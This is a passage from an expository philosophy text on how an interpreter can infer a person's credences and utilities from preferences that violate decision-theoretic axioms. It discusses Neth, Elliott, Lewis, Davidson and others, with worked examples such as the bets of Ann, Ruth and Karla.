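The converse needs a small correction. Neth counts Ann as thinking X at least as likely as Y if she finds the bet on X at least as good with *some* pair of prizes. Suppose she would rather stake $1 on heads than on tails, but would rather stake $2 on tails than on heads. By this definition, she thinks each result at least as likely as the other, so she thinks them equally likely. This ranking is a qualitative probability, even though her preferences violate outcome independence. The equivalence holds for anyone who satisfies outcome independence, so the interpreter should check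 that axiom first.

A qualitative probability may still not fit any numerical one, as Ines's judgements about five states showed. Event richness rules out cases like hers. It implies that for every number n, the states divide into n events that Ann considers equally likely. Let k be the largest number of these events that, taken together, she considers no more likely than rain. Then

p(rain) = the limit of k/n as n increases.

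Neth compares this to measuring the area of a shape by drawing finer and finer grids over it and counting the squares inside. He proves that the resulting function is the only probability function that matches all of Ann's comparisons.

Suppose the interpreter holds a draw from 100 tickets, and Ann doesn't mind which single ticket carries her dollar. She therefore thinks the tickets equally likely, and by the alternative prize axiom it makes no difference which 31 of them the interpreter picks. She would rather have the dollar on rain than on 31 tickets, but would rather have it on 32 tickets than on rain. A probability function that fits these preferences must give each ticket 0.01, so her credence in rain lies between 0.31 and 0.32. Larger draws narrow the range:

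| Tickets (n) | Most tickets she ranks no higher than rain (k) | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 314 | 0.314 to 0.315 |
| 10,000 | 3,141 | 0.3141 to 0.3142 |

The range is never wider than 1/n. The limit of the fractions k/n can be irrational, so Ann's credence could be π/10.

Ann's Allais preferences don't affect this calculation, and neither does the rule that produces them, as long as it makes her always prefer a better chance of the same prize. If she squares probabilities, then on a scale where the dollar is worth 1, the bet on 31 tickets is worth about 0.096 to her, the bet on rain about 0.099 and the bet on 32 tickets about 0.102, so she still ranks the bet on rain between the other two.

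The interpreter has learned how likely Ann thinks rain is, but nothing about how much she wants $5m. Neth considers it an advantage to measure belief separately from utility. His method works even for an agent who distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad, whereas Ramsey's needs outcomes with finely graded values.

### Bets that no probability fits

Leo, who has Ellsberg's preferences, would rather bet on a red ball than on a black one. A yellow ball can't also be red or black, so the alternative prize axiom requires him to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but he prefers "black or yellow". The interpreter can set aside Ann's preferences but not Leo's, because Leo's are all among test acts with the same prizes. Neth's theorem doesn't apply to him as long as the outcomes are sums of money.

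Neth accepts this limit because he aims to measure credences that obey the laws of probability, and no probability function fits Leo's bets. For the same reason, he leaves out people who can't compare some events, such as someone with no view on whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow.

Gamblers are a more awkward case. Someone who enjoys a thrill might prefer a dollar on a coin toss to a dollar for certain, which violates the certain prize axiom. Neth doesn't think this means the gambler has no credences, since the gambler presumably prefers the coin toss because she thinks the result is uncertain. The interpreter could treat a dollar won by luck as a different outcome from a dollar received for certain, but Neth worries that redescribing outcomes in this way could make the axioms trivial.

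The theorem also excludes some ordinary confusions. Suppose Ann prefers a bet that pays a dollar on "a flood caused by heavy rain" to one that pays a dollar on "a flood". By the certain prize axiom, a bet on a flood with some other cause is at least as good as nothing. If both options also pay out on a flood caused by heavy rain, the alternative prize axiom implies that a bet on any flood is at least as good as a bet on a flood caused by heavy rain, which contradicts Ann's preference.

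The theorem's framework cannot represent some other mistakes. Suppose Ann would pay more for a bet that a jar holds 1,001 beans than for a bet that it holds 7 × 11 × 13 beans, because she hasn't done the multiplication. In Savage's framework an event is a set of states, and both descriptions pick out the same set, so they define a single bet, which Ann cannot prefer to itself.

### Gambles with two outcomes

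Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents allows for mistakes like these. He treats events and prizes as propositions, which a person can believe to be true or false, and he allows two propositions to differ even when each logically implies the other. His axioms constrain only the person's preferences among outcomes and two-outcome gambles, so she may rank more complicated acts however she likes.

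Consider a gamble that yields prize a if P is true and prize b if P is false. Elliott's formula for its utility is

U(gamble) = Cr(P) × U(a and P) + Cr(not-P) × U(b and not-P),

where Cr is the person's credence. The formula uses "a and P" because a prize can be worth more in some circumstances than in others, as an umbrella is on a wet day. Elliott handles this by admitting only gambles in which the person believes that each prize implies the condition on which she would win it. "An umbrella on a wet day" implies that the day is wet. If she believes that a implies P, she should see no difference between a and "a and P", and so should value them equally. The interpreter can then use U(a) in place of U(a and P).

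Elliott considers three versions of this requirement: the person believes that the prize implies the condition, she correctly recognises that it does, or the implication is obvious to everyone. He prefers the first, which requires only belief. Perhaps very few implications are obvious to everyone, in which case the third version could leave the interpreter with too few gambles.

The interpreter now needs to know some of the person's beliefs before measuring the rest. Elliott suggests a partial check. If she believes that P implies Q, she should be indifferent between P and "P and Q", and between otherwise identical gambles on them. If she isn't indifferent, she probably doesn't have that belief. If the check leaves several possibilities open, the interpreter can assume that her beliefs about what implies what are mostly correct.

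The measurement follows Ramsey. The interpreter builds a utility scale from even-chance gambles, then finds where a gamble on P falls on that scale. The person's credence in P is the gamble's distance from its worse prize, as a fraction of the distance between its two prizes.

Her credences in P and not-P add up to 1, and if she believes that two propositions are equivalent, she has the same credence in both. Her credences don't have to satisfy the other laws of probability. In one of Elliott's examples, a gamble on P lies three quarters of the way from the worse prize to the better one, while a gamble on "P or Q" with the same prizes lies only a quarter of the way. If P is rain and Q is snow, she has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in "rain or snow". Her credences are not monotonic, because she is less confident of "rain or snow" than of rain, which implies it. They aren't additive either,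 because adding a credence in snow without rain to 0.75 can't give 0.25.

She doesn't have to be logically omniscient. Her credence in "it will rain or it won't" could be 0.5, and she can have different credences in the two descriptions of the bean jar until she does the multiplication. Non-additive and imprecise models of belief, such as those in Choquet and maxmin expected utility, still require credences to be monotonic, so Elliott's theorem covers people they exclude.

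The theorem allows so much because its axioms hardly connect one proposition with another. Elliott calls this "a feature, not a bug", since ordinary people's credences are probably incoherent. But an interpreter who measures Ann's credence in rain can infer almost nothing about her credence in "rain or snow". Under Neth's axioms, however, her credence in "rain or snow" must be at least as high as her credence in rain.

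### Caution that looks like belief

Elliott points out that Allais's problem needs gambles with three outcomes, so it cannot be stated within Elliott's restricted set. He thinks people probably come close to maximising expected utility in simpler cases. The common ratio effect is a problem for this view, because it arises with two-outcome gambles.

Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. An interpreter who uses Elliott's formula can fit both preferences only by giving her a credence that differs from a chance she knows. For example, with u($0) = 0 and u($4,000) = 1, the interpreter could give her a credence of 0.75 in winning the 80 per cent gamble and set u($3,000) at 0.78. But since she knows the odds, it is much more natural to say that she is cautious than that she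 misjudges her chance of winning.

Elliott thinks the interpreter should then consider what the agent would prefer if she were neutral towards risk, which is hard to find out. Neth's method avoids this difficulty by comparing bets only with other bets for the same prizes. For measuring belief, it is more important that the two bets in each comparison have the same outcomes than that each bet has only two.

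### When gambles on the same event disagree

Elliott has doubts about one of his own axioms, A9. It requires a gamble on P to lie the same fraction of the way in value between its two prizes, whatever the prizes are. Without it, the formula could give different credences in P for different gambles.

He considers this the least plausible axiom in his theorem. People would satisfy it only if they had precise credences and always calculated expected utilities exactly. It also implies restricted versions of independence, the sure-thing principle and Savage's probability principle, which are among the most disputed axioms in the classical theories.

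If the interpreter drops A9, the remaining axioms still determine the person's utilities, but each proposition gets an interval instead of a single credence. The interval is the smallest one that contains every fraction found in her gambles on that proposition. Elliott's example has four outcomes, which could have utilities of 12, 8, 4 and 0:

| Utility if P is true | Utility if P is false | Utility of the gamble | Fraction of the way up |
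|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

No single credence fits both gambles, so the interval for P is [1/4, 1/2]. Suppose the person is offered another gamble, which yields 12 if P is true and 0 if it is false. If she values it at 4, a third of the way from 0 to 12, the interval stays the same. If she values it at 2.4, only a fifth of the way, the interval widens to [1/5, 1/2].

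Elliott reads this interval as a bound on her credence, not as the credence itself. If she roughly follows expected utility, her credence probably lies between 1/4 and 1/2. She might have a precise credence of 0.4 and value gambles inconsistently, or she might have a vague credence ranging from 0.3 to 0.45. The interpreter needs other information to decide between these descriptions. In Bewley's theory, by contrast, the set of probabilities describes the agent's beliefs and determines which acts she can't rank.

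A bound can still be useful. If Ruth's bets on rain gave credences of 0.75 and 0.5, the interpreter could attribute to her a credence from 0.5 to 0.75 without deciding which prizes to trust. That is enough to say that she thinks rain at least as likely as not.

The interpreter should also include bets against the event. Elliott defines the interval using only gambles that pay the better prize if P is true, but he also claims that if the interval for P is [1/4, 1/2], the interval for not-P must be [1/2, 3/4], which doesn't follow from his definition. Suppose someone values a bet on rain at 0.25 and a bet against rain at 0.25, where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The definition gives her a credence of exactly 0.25 in both rain and no rain. If the interpreter also treats the bet against rain as a gamble on rain with the prizes reversed, that bet implies a credence of 0.75 in rain,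 and the interval for rain becomes [0.25, 0.75]. The interval for no rain is then also [0.25, 0.75], as Elliott's claim requires. The wider interval is also safer, since she may have a credence of 0.5 and be equally cautious about both bets.

A new gamble can only widen Elliott's interval or leave it unchanged, whereas a larger draw of tickets narrows the range for Ann's credence. One careless valuation can widen the interval a lot, even if a hundred others agree closely. An interpreter with many valuations would do better to look at how they cluster than to use only the two extremes.

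Elliott also considers people who can't compare every gamble with every prize. Suppose Ruth prefers a bet that pays £100 if it rains to £30 for certain, prefers £60 to the bet, and can't compare the bet with any sum in between. Her utilities for £30 and £60 are 0.5 and 0.75, so her credence in rain is again a range from 0.5 to 0.75, this time because her preferences have gaps rather than because they conflict. An interpreter who offered her no sums between £30 and £60 would find the same range even if her credence were precise. The interpreter should therefore try sums in between before concluding that her beliefs are vague.

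### Treating every act as a lottery

An interpreter who assumes more about a person's other preferences can also predict more of them. In 1992 the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler derived subjective probabilities without assuming expected utility. As Neth explains, their axioms are weaker than Savage's but still require preferences to be complete and to respect stochastic dominance. They called people who satisfy these axioms probabilistically sophisticated. Such a person treats every act as a lottery, caring only about how likely it is to yield each prize, and she prefers better chances of better prizes.

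Ann can be probabilistically sophisticated despite her Allais preferences, since squaring probabilities in the risk-weighted formula respects dominance. Leo can't be, because no probability function fits his bets. Neither can someone who chooses a dominated lottery or someone who can't rank two careers.

Suppose the interpreter renumbers the tickets in B, so that ticket 100 pays nothing instead of ticket 1, and tickets 90 to 99 pay $5m instead of tickets 2 to 11. If Ann is probabilistically sophisticated and thinks the tickets equally likely, she must be indifferent between the two versions. Neth's axioms allow her to prefer either version or to have no view, so the interpreter can't use them to predict this choice, even when they fix all her credences.

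### What different prizes can reveal

Neth's method ignores how much of one prize would make up for the loss of another. Elliott's *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* shows that this information can be useful when there are few events to compare. His theorem starts from two separate relations, the agent's preferences and her judgements about which events are more likely, and he treats both as real states of mind.

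Suppose Pia, Max and Zoe maximise expected utility and distinguish only three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia's credences | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Max's credences | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Zoe's credences | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |

All three think state 1 exactly as likely as states 2 and 3 together, and state 2 more likely than state 3. They also agree on every other comparison between events. An interpreter who offered them only test acts on these events would learn that each one's credence in state 2 is between 1/4 and 1/2, but couldn't tell the three apart.

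Varying the prizes distinguishes them. Pia is indifferent between one unit of utility in state 1 and three units in state 3, so she must think state 1 three times as likely as state 3. She is also indifferent between one unit in state 2 and two in state 3. Her credences are therefore in the ratio 3:2:1, and since they add up to 1, they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Max would need four units in state 3 to make up for one in state 1, and Zoe would need five.

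Elliott measures these units by assuming that neighbouring outcomes in the person's ranking are equally far apart in utility. He acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic and that the result doesn't depend on it. He chose his axioms to simplify the proof rather than to describe real people. The theorem also requires that the person value every act by its expected utility, so it doesn't apply to Ann. It is still relevant to her because it shows what an interpreter may lose by using only bets with the same prizes.

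It also challenges one interpretation of Neth's result. Neth suggests that people's comparisons of likelihood might be psychologically real while the numbers are only a convenient way to describe them. If belief consisted only of the comparisons among these events, Pia, Max and Zoe would have the same beliefs. But they would trade prizes at different rates, and Elliott thinks the best explanation is that their degrees of confidence differ. He compares confidence to density. Putting two identical blocks together doesn't double their density, so ratios of density have to be understood through mass and volume. Ratios of confidence might similarly depend on how confidence combines with utility.

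Someone who takes comparisons as basic can reply that the three people would differ in other comparisons. If they also had views about a draw from 100 tickets, Pia would rather win a prize if one of 37 chosen tickets is drawn than if state 2 occurs, while Max and Zoe would rather win it if state 2 occurs. A revised version of *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* finds that comparisons of conditional likelihood, such as how likely state 2 is if state 1 doesn't occur, also distinguish Pia from the others, but not Max from Zoe. The paper argues that any proposed extra structure needs independent support. This is a fair demand if Max and Zoe have never thought about tickets. An interpreter who can offer them a draw has an easier task, because their choices about the tickets reveal the difference without any assumption about expected utility.

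### What the interpreter must already have

Event richness, like Savage's richness axiom, excludes anyone who distinguishes only finitely many states, and Neth acknowledges that his theorem relies mainly on it. He treats it as a condition for measuring precise credences, not for having them. That seems right, and an interpreter rarely needs a precise credence. Comparisons with 100 tickets can narrow a credence to a range of one percentage point, which is enough for most purposes, as long as the person's judgements about rain and the tickets fit some probability function. The more serious practical difficulty is that someone who dislikes unknown chances might prefer a bet on 31 tickets to a bet on rain even though she thinks rain is more likely.

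Elliott's 2017 theorem requires many outcomes rather than many events. For every outcome, there must be an equally good one that she believes implies a proposition with an even chance, such as that a coin lands heads. The theorem's original form also requires every gamble to be exactly as good to her as some outcome or some even-chance gamble. Neth's method therefore suits a person who cares about few things but can compare many events, while Elliott's suits a person who makes fine distinctions in value among many things but has views about only a few propositions.

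Both methods require the interpreter to know in advance which propositions a person has attitudes to. Elliott says explicitly that his theorem can measure how confident someone is of a proposition if she has some degree of confidence in it, but can't show whether she does. Suppose the interpreter offers Ruth a bet on whether the runway in Lima is longer than three kilometres, and she values it at £30. The interpreter can't tell from her answer whether she has had a view about the runway for years or formed one when she heard the offer.

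Savage's and Neth's theorems assume that the person has a credence in every event in the domain, while Jeffrey's assumes that she has credences in exactly the propositions she has preferences about. Elliott also notes that a Savage-style framework can't assign a person credences about her own choices, because the states must be independent of what she does. If Ruth is 90 per cent confident that she will choose Rome, her bets in that framework can't show it.

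The table compares what each approach permits, what it requires and what it gives the interpreter.

| Approach | Violations permitted | Remaining demands | What the interpreter recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test acts with the same prizes | Allais preferences, dominated choices, and cycles or gaps elsewhere | Orderly and additive bets; endless finer events | One probability function, but no utilities |
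| Probabilistic sophistication | Allais preferences | Complete preferences that respect stochastic dominance; endless finer events | One probability function and a ranking of lotteries |
| Two-outcome gambles with A9 | Any preferences about more complicated acts; incoherent credences | Expected utility for two-outcome gambles; many outcomes | A credence for each proposition, and utilities |
| Two-outcome gambles without A9 | The same, plus conflicting gambles on one proposition | Expected utility for even-chance gambles and roughly for others; many outcomes | An interval for each credence, and utilities |
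| Preferences plus comparisons of likelihood | None | Expected utility for all acts; equally spaced outcomes | One probability function, even with few events, and utilities |

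## Using evidence other than preferences, and when to attribute nothing

Suppose Ruth's bets on rain imply a credence of 0.75 when the better prize is £100, but 0.5 when it is £30. The bets alone don't show which figure to trust. The interpreter could find out whether she has looked at the barometer, what she told her neighbour about tomorrow's weather, and whether rain would surprise her.

### What beliefs do besides guiding choices

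Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that degrees of belief explain many things besides preferences. A meteorologist becomes more confident of rain because she has changed her mind about where the weather systems are. Someone is sad because she doubts she will get the job she applied for, and an athlete performs badly because he expects to fail. Patients who are confident that their medicine works often improve even when it is a placebo, and not because they chose something that maximised their expected utility.

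If a man thinks there is an intruder in his house, he will tend to bet on it, feel afraid and say so. If his belief were only a disposition to bet, it would be a mystery why he also felt afraid. Christensen thinks that a single state, the man's degree of belief, produces all three. Ramsey had tried to set feelings aside by saying that he was measuring belief only as a basis of action, but people don't have one state of opinion for choosing and another for their emotional lives.

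This is a problem even when a person's preferences satisfy every axiom. One set of credences might fit her preferences while another fits her inferences and emotions much better, and the second might be the better attribution overall. Christensen also mentions the philosopher Lyle Zynda's argument that credences which break the laws of probability can produce the same preferences as coherent ones, if the agent combines them with her utilities in an unusual way. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.56 in rain and 0.06 in a dry day, and take the square root of each before weighing the prizes. She would bet just like someone with credences of 0.75 and 0.25. Other evidence could help in principle, but it would be hard to tell from someone's fear whether her credence was 0.75 or 0.56.

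Emotions can also mislead. Suppose someone knows that cockroaches are harmless but leaves the room when she sees one. She would pay £20 to sit elsewhere and £1,000 to avoid a particular illness. If the interpreter treats pounds as utilities, her behaviour fits a credence of 0.02 that the cockroach will give her the illness, but it also fits a credence of zero and strong disgust. If she tells her children that cockroaches are harmless and doesn't worry about a friend who stays in the room, disgust is the better explanation. An interpreter who relied on her fear alone, as one might with the man and the intruder, would get her belief wrong. And if she wishes she could make herself stay, leaving the room may not show what she wants either.

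### Lewis's two constraints

In 1974 David Lewis proposed a method of interpretation based on what ordinary people assume about the mind. He treated these assumptions as a theory made up of platitudes, such as that injury usually causes pain and that people try to avoid pain. Together, the platitudes give each mental state a role, which consists of its typical causes and effects. To be in pain is to be in whatever state plays the role of pain, and a person's beliefs and desires are the states that best play the roles of belief and desire.

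Two of his principles apply directly to credences and utilities:

- Rationalisation: the interpreter should assign credences and utilities that make sense of the person's behaviour, roughly by making her an expected utility maximiser.
- Charity: the interpreter should assign credences that would be reasonable given her evidence, and basic desires that make sense for the kind of creature she is and the life she has led.

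An interpretation can rationalise an agent's choices without being charitable. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams describes a "bubble" interpretation, on which someone thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care whether it does. This interpretation could fit all her choices, but the belief would be unreasonable for anyone who had ever read a newspaper.

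Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that Lewis's 1974 paper doesn't make clear what to do when the principles of rationalisation and charity conflict. In 1983 Lewis put rationalisation first. The interpreter looks for credences and utilities that fit the person's preferences, including those she would have if she learned various things, and then uses charity to choose among those that fit equally well. If someone violates a necessary axiom, no credences and utilities fit her preferences perfectly, so the interpreter must use charity to choose among imperfect fits.

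Ruth's conflicting bets are a case of this kind. Suppose it rains on half the days where she lives, and the barometer falls before three quarters of the wet days and a quarter of the dry ones. If Ruth knows this and has seen the barometer fall, her credence in rain should be

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

Her bets are the same whether or not she has looked at the barometer, but the interpreter should attribute a credence of 0.75 to her if she has and 0.5 if she hasn't. The interpreter should then look for something unusual in how she treats the £30 bet if she has looked, and in how she treats the £100 bet if she hasn't.

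This assumes Ruth responds sensibly to the barometer. She might think a falling barometer means fine weather, or have forgotten how often it is wrong. The interpreter can check by asking her what a fall means, or by seeing whether her bets change when the needle moves.

Charity is less useful when the agent's evidence doesn't favour any particular credence. Leo, who has Ellsberg's preferences, knows that one of the three balls in his urn is red but has no evidence about how many are black. A credence of 1/3 in black seems reasonable, and so does believing only that the chance is somewhere from 0 to 2/3. The interpreter can't infer from Leo's evidence whether he has a best guess that he distrusts or no best guess at all.

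### Davidson and the interpretation of speech

The easiest way to find out what Ruth believes about the weather is to ask her. But to understand her answer, the interpreter has to know what her words mean, and what she means by them is connected to what she believes. If she looks at a clear sky and says "rain", she may have an odd belief about the weather, or she may be using the word in an unusual way.

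Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) explain in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that Davidson couldn't use Ramsey's gambles because he wanted to work out what an agent's words mean as well as what she believes and desires. The interpreter would have to describe the gambles to her in words, and so would already need to know her language.

Davidson therefore turned to Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent has preferences about which propositions are true. He replaced the propositions with sentences in the agent's own language. The interpreter observes which of two sentences the agent would rather have true, without yet knowing what either means.

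The interpreter first looks for the words that express logical relations. In Jeffrey's theory, a sentence that is certain to be true has a utility of 0, because it isn't news. Either a sentence or its negation is certain to be true, so

p(s) × u(s) + p(not-s) × u(not-s) = 0.

If s is good news, not-s must be bad news. An expression that always turns welcome sentences into unwelcome ones, and vice versa, might therefore mean "not". Davidson used the agent's preferences to identify a connective meaning "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not".

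Once the interpreter knows the logical structure of the sentences, they can use Jeffrey's theory to estimate the agent's credences and work out which sentences she holds true. They then assign meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible. Davidson also called this charity, but Lewis's principle of charity concerns what it would be reasonable to believe rather than what is true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the first stage puzzling, since an agent might pick one sentence over another because she believes it or because she wants it to be true.

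Davidson's method therefore relies heavily on the agent's preferences being orderly. But he also thought that people could be irrational, though only against a largely rational background. Ruth's cycle among Rome, Oslo and Lima helps to show why that background is needed. To say that she prefers Lima to Rome, the interpreter needs some reason to think that her choice is about Rome. The interpreter has one because she says that Rome is in Italy, looks up flights there and expects to see the Colosseum. If nothing she said or did in connection with "Rome" made sense, the interpreter would have no reason to think that she had a preference about Rome, and so no reason to think that her preferences were cyclic.

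If this is right, anyone whose violation the interpreter can describe in detail must have many beliefs and desires. But Ruth's cycle is intelligible because of her ordinary beliefs and sensible plans. Her preferences needn't also satisfy Savage's axioms, or any other complete list of axioms, for us to understand it.

### Three ways for a decision theory to fail

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about an agent, Karla, but nothing about what she thinks or what her words mean. Lewis and Davidson thought such an interpreter could work out her beliefs and desires, which would help explain how mental facts depend on physical ones. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing decision theory lets the interpreter do this. Each either allows several conflicting answers, makes demands ordinary people don't meet, or requires information the interpreter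 couldn't get.

Jeffrey's theory leaves conflicting answers. Suppose Karla is waiting for news about her job. These two attributions fit the same preferences:

| News | Credence (first) | Utility (first) | Credence (second) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| No change | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

Credence times utility is the same in both attributions: 0.6 for promotion, 0 for no change and −0.6 for dismissal. They also agree on how Karla ranks less specific news. "Promotion or no change", for example, has a utility of 0.86 in the first and 0.71 in the second, so in both she ranks it between a promotion and no change. But in the first attribution she thinks no change is more likely than a promotion, and in the second she thinks a promotion is more likely.

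Davidson compared this kind of indeterminacy to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the comparison doesn't work here because a change of scale can't alter which of two things is hotter. Lewis accepted indeterminacy only where the agent's own attitudes were confused, as a compulsive thief's desires might be. If Karla has a definite opinion about which outcome is more likely, Lewis would say the interpreter needs further constraints.

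Charity could favour one attribution over another. If Karla's company has told her that it promotes 45 per cent of people in her position and dismisses 15 per cent, the second attribution is more reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't apply charity without knowing how Karla understood her evidence and what she believed before she received it, and the interpreter can't learn this directly from her preferences or the physical facts. This is a serious difficulty for someone who starts with only physical facts, but a colleague who speaks Karla's language can ask her.

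Williams recommends choosing the attribution on which the agent responds best to her reasons, both in what she believes and in what she wants. This standard is substantive rationality, which requires her attitudes to be reasonable as well as consistent. It excludes the bubble interpretation, since Karla has plenty of evidence that the world extends beyond her office. But it may not settle what she thinks about her job, if reasonable people in her position could disagree about the chance of dismissal and how bad it would be. Hattiangadi argued in 2020 that Williams's proposal still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. If the agent violates the axioms, the interpreter may also explain away her real mistakes by choosing an attribution that makes her seem more reasonable.

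Savage's theory gives a single answer but has requirements that ordinary people don't meet, such as having preferences about acts that give the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu reduced the number of such acts to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that even one is too many to require if Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone. They think a theory of what it is to have beliefs must apply to everyone who has them.

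In Elliott's reading of Lewis, folk psychology describes the typical member of a population, so no individual has to satisfy it. The interpreter matches physical states, such as brain states, to mental states by how they typically behave. Suppose a certain brain state usually makes people bet as if their credence in rain were 0.75. If Ruth is in that state, she has that credence, even if the state doesn't affect her bets in the usual way.

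This answers the objection that Savage's axioms are too demanding, but it works better for unusual violations than for common ones. So many people have Allais's or Ellsberg's preferences that a typical person may not maximise expected utility either. Elliott thinks the theory can simplify as long as it does fairly well on average. But a representation theorem guarantees a single answer only if the axioms hold, so an interpreter who settles for a rough fit may again face several attributions that fit about equally well. Interpreters also can't yet identify a credence of 0.75 in someone's brain.

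Some theories require more evidence than observable choices can provide. Joyce adds judgements about which propositions are more likely, and treats these as separate from the agent's preferences. Bradley adds preferences about conditionals. In his example, someone would rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but can't offer her a choice that would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents also requires the interpreter to already know some of the agent's beliefs.

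An interpreter who shares a language with Karla can ask which outcome she thinks more likely, or which conditional would be better news. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson exclude this evidence because they are testing whether someone could work out Karla's mental states from the physical facts. Their argument is a strong objection to using existing theorems for that purpose, but Karla's friends can still combine her choices with what she says and what they know she has seen. In doing so, they rely on having already interpreted much of her speech and behaviour.

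### Defining credences so that violators have none

Someone could respond to all these difficulties by saying that people who violate the axioms don't have credences or utilities. Meacham and Weisberg examine versions of this view in which this claim follows from a definition.

In one version, the theorist stipulates that "credence" means whatever the representation theorem assigns to people who satisfy the axioms. Nobody can show that this stipulation is false, but it doesn't support conclusions about what people ordinarily mean by confidence. Christensen similarly argues that definitions based on preferences matter for the theory of rational belief only if they pick out the states people were already asking about. Ann can lack credences in the stipulated sense and still be more confident of rain than of snow.

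The other version is an explication, which replaces a vague ordinary concept with a more precise one for some theoretical purpose. An explication can depart from ordinary usage if the new concept is useful enough. For example, a chemist's definition of salt excludes some things people call salt and includes others they don't. But a definition of credence that applies only to people who satisfy all of Savage's axioms presumably applies to nobody, since the axioms require infinitely many states and everyone distinguishes only finitely many. It could describe an ideal but couldn't explain anyone's behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that every account of this type is either inaccurate or uninteresting.

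A strict definition also makes credences oddly fragile. Suppose Ruth satisfies all the axioms until she misreads the price of a holiday in Lima and her preferences form a cycle. She would lose all her credences, including her credence in rain, and regain them when someone pointed out her mistake. A theorist could avoid this by applying the definition only to preferences that don't involve holidays, but would then be attributing credences to someone who violates an axiom.

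Few of the people who developed the theorems seem to have held the strict view. Elliott notes that Ramsey allowed for people with incoherent beliefs, and that Savage thought people who violated his axioms still had degrees of belief. Patrick Maher said that maximising expected utility relative to certain credences and utilities was sufficient for having them but not necessary. None of them explained in much detail how to interpret people whose preferences violated the axioms. An economist may still want a definition for a particular experiment that applies only to choices that satisfy the axioms. If a subject's choices violate them, the economist should report that the method gave no result, not that the subject had no beliefs.

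### The indifferent monk

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen Buddhist monk who believes the mountain across a valley is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, like the two people in nirvana whom Konek described, so we can't learn what he believes from bets on the mountain. Christensen had earlier imagined a similar being, as well as an ordinary person who gradually cares less about everything. She doesn't seem to lose her beliefs when she stops caring about the last thing.

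One could object that nobody can be so indifferent, since surely the monk would rather not be kicked in the shins. Elliott thinks this misses the point, because the same problem can arise for people with ordinary preferences. Their preferences may fit several sets of credences, as Karla's did.

He accepts that the monk is a counterexample to the claim that a person's current preferences always determine her credences, but he thinks credences could still be defined by the preferences they *would* produce. Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, are indifferent to everything but have credences of 0.75 and 0.5 that it will snow. If they came to want a bowl of rice and kept their beliefs, Zee would rather win it if it snows than if a fair coin lands heads, while Zed would be indifferent between the two bets. Learning new facts wouldn't reveal the difference, because they still wouldn't care about the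 results, and charity wouldn't help if they had led the same life. The interpreter has to consider what they would prefer if their desires changed.

Elliott illustrates this with a transparent robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An interpreter works out what preferences the robot would have if its beliefs stayed the same but its desires varied. Two different sets of beliefs would produce the same preferences with some sets of desires, but not with every possible set. For Karla, it would be enough to know whether she would rather bet on a promotion or on no change if she cared only about the prize and not about her job.

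Christensen anticipated this kind of reply, objecting that the monk might be unable to acquire desires, or that acquiring them might change or destroy his beliefs. Elliott can answer that the same kind of state in more typical people would combine with their desires in the normal way. But this assumes that the monk has something in common with them apart from his beliefs, such as a brain that works like theirs. Elliott would find it much harder to explain a monk who was the only member of his kind and could never want anything.

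Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence should be a primitive concept, which theorists use without defining it in other terms. A roughly Bayesian theory would still connect credences to evidence and choice. On this view, the monk's indifference removes one source of evidence about his credences, and Ann's Allais preferences are no reason to doubt that she has credences.

Treating credence as primitive doesn't settle which number an interpreter should attribute to an agent, or why numbers are appropriate at all. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.75 and her credence in a dry day is 0.25, it should mean something to say that she is three times as confident of rain. Elliott argues that preferences are uniquely important in explaining such numbers, because they supply the ratios between utility differences that Ramsey's method uses. Someone who treats credence as primitive might instead use how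 Ruth's confidence in rain compares with her confidence in various outcomes of a draw of numbered tickets.

### How much disorder is too much

Even someone who believes that most violators have credences and utilities should allow that some behaviour isn't a sign of either. Elliott describes beliefs and desires as the states, if any, that come close enough to playing the right roles and closer than anything else. He doesn't say how close is close enough. Neither Lewis nor Davidson gave a figure, and nobody seems to have proposed a threshold of disorder above which an interpreter should attribute nothing.

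The number of violations wouldn't be a good threshold for attributing nothing. Suppose Vic tosses a coin to choose between any two holidays. Only two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three holidays are cycles, so his choices will look transitive three quarters of the time. Ruth, who has real opinions about Rome, Oslo and Lima, would do worse than Vic if we counted violations. With ten holidays there are 45 pairs, and Vic's chance of producing a transitive ranking falls to about one in ten million. Asking more questions therefore helps, and so does repeating them. Vic would choose each holiday in a pair about half the time, whereas Ruth chose Rome over Oslo 90 times out of 100.

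Regular behaviour isn't enough to justify attributing a preference for what is chosen. Someone might always choose whichever of two holidays is on the left of the page. If Rome were on the left, he would predictably choose it, but he would choose the other holiday if the interpreter swapped the columns. His choices would therefore be evidence of a habit, not of a preference for Rome.

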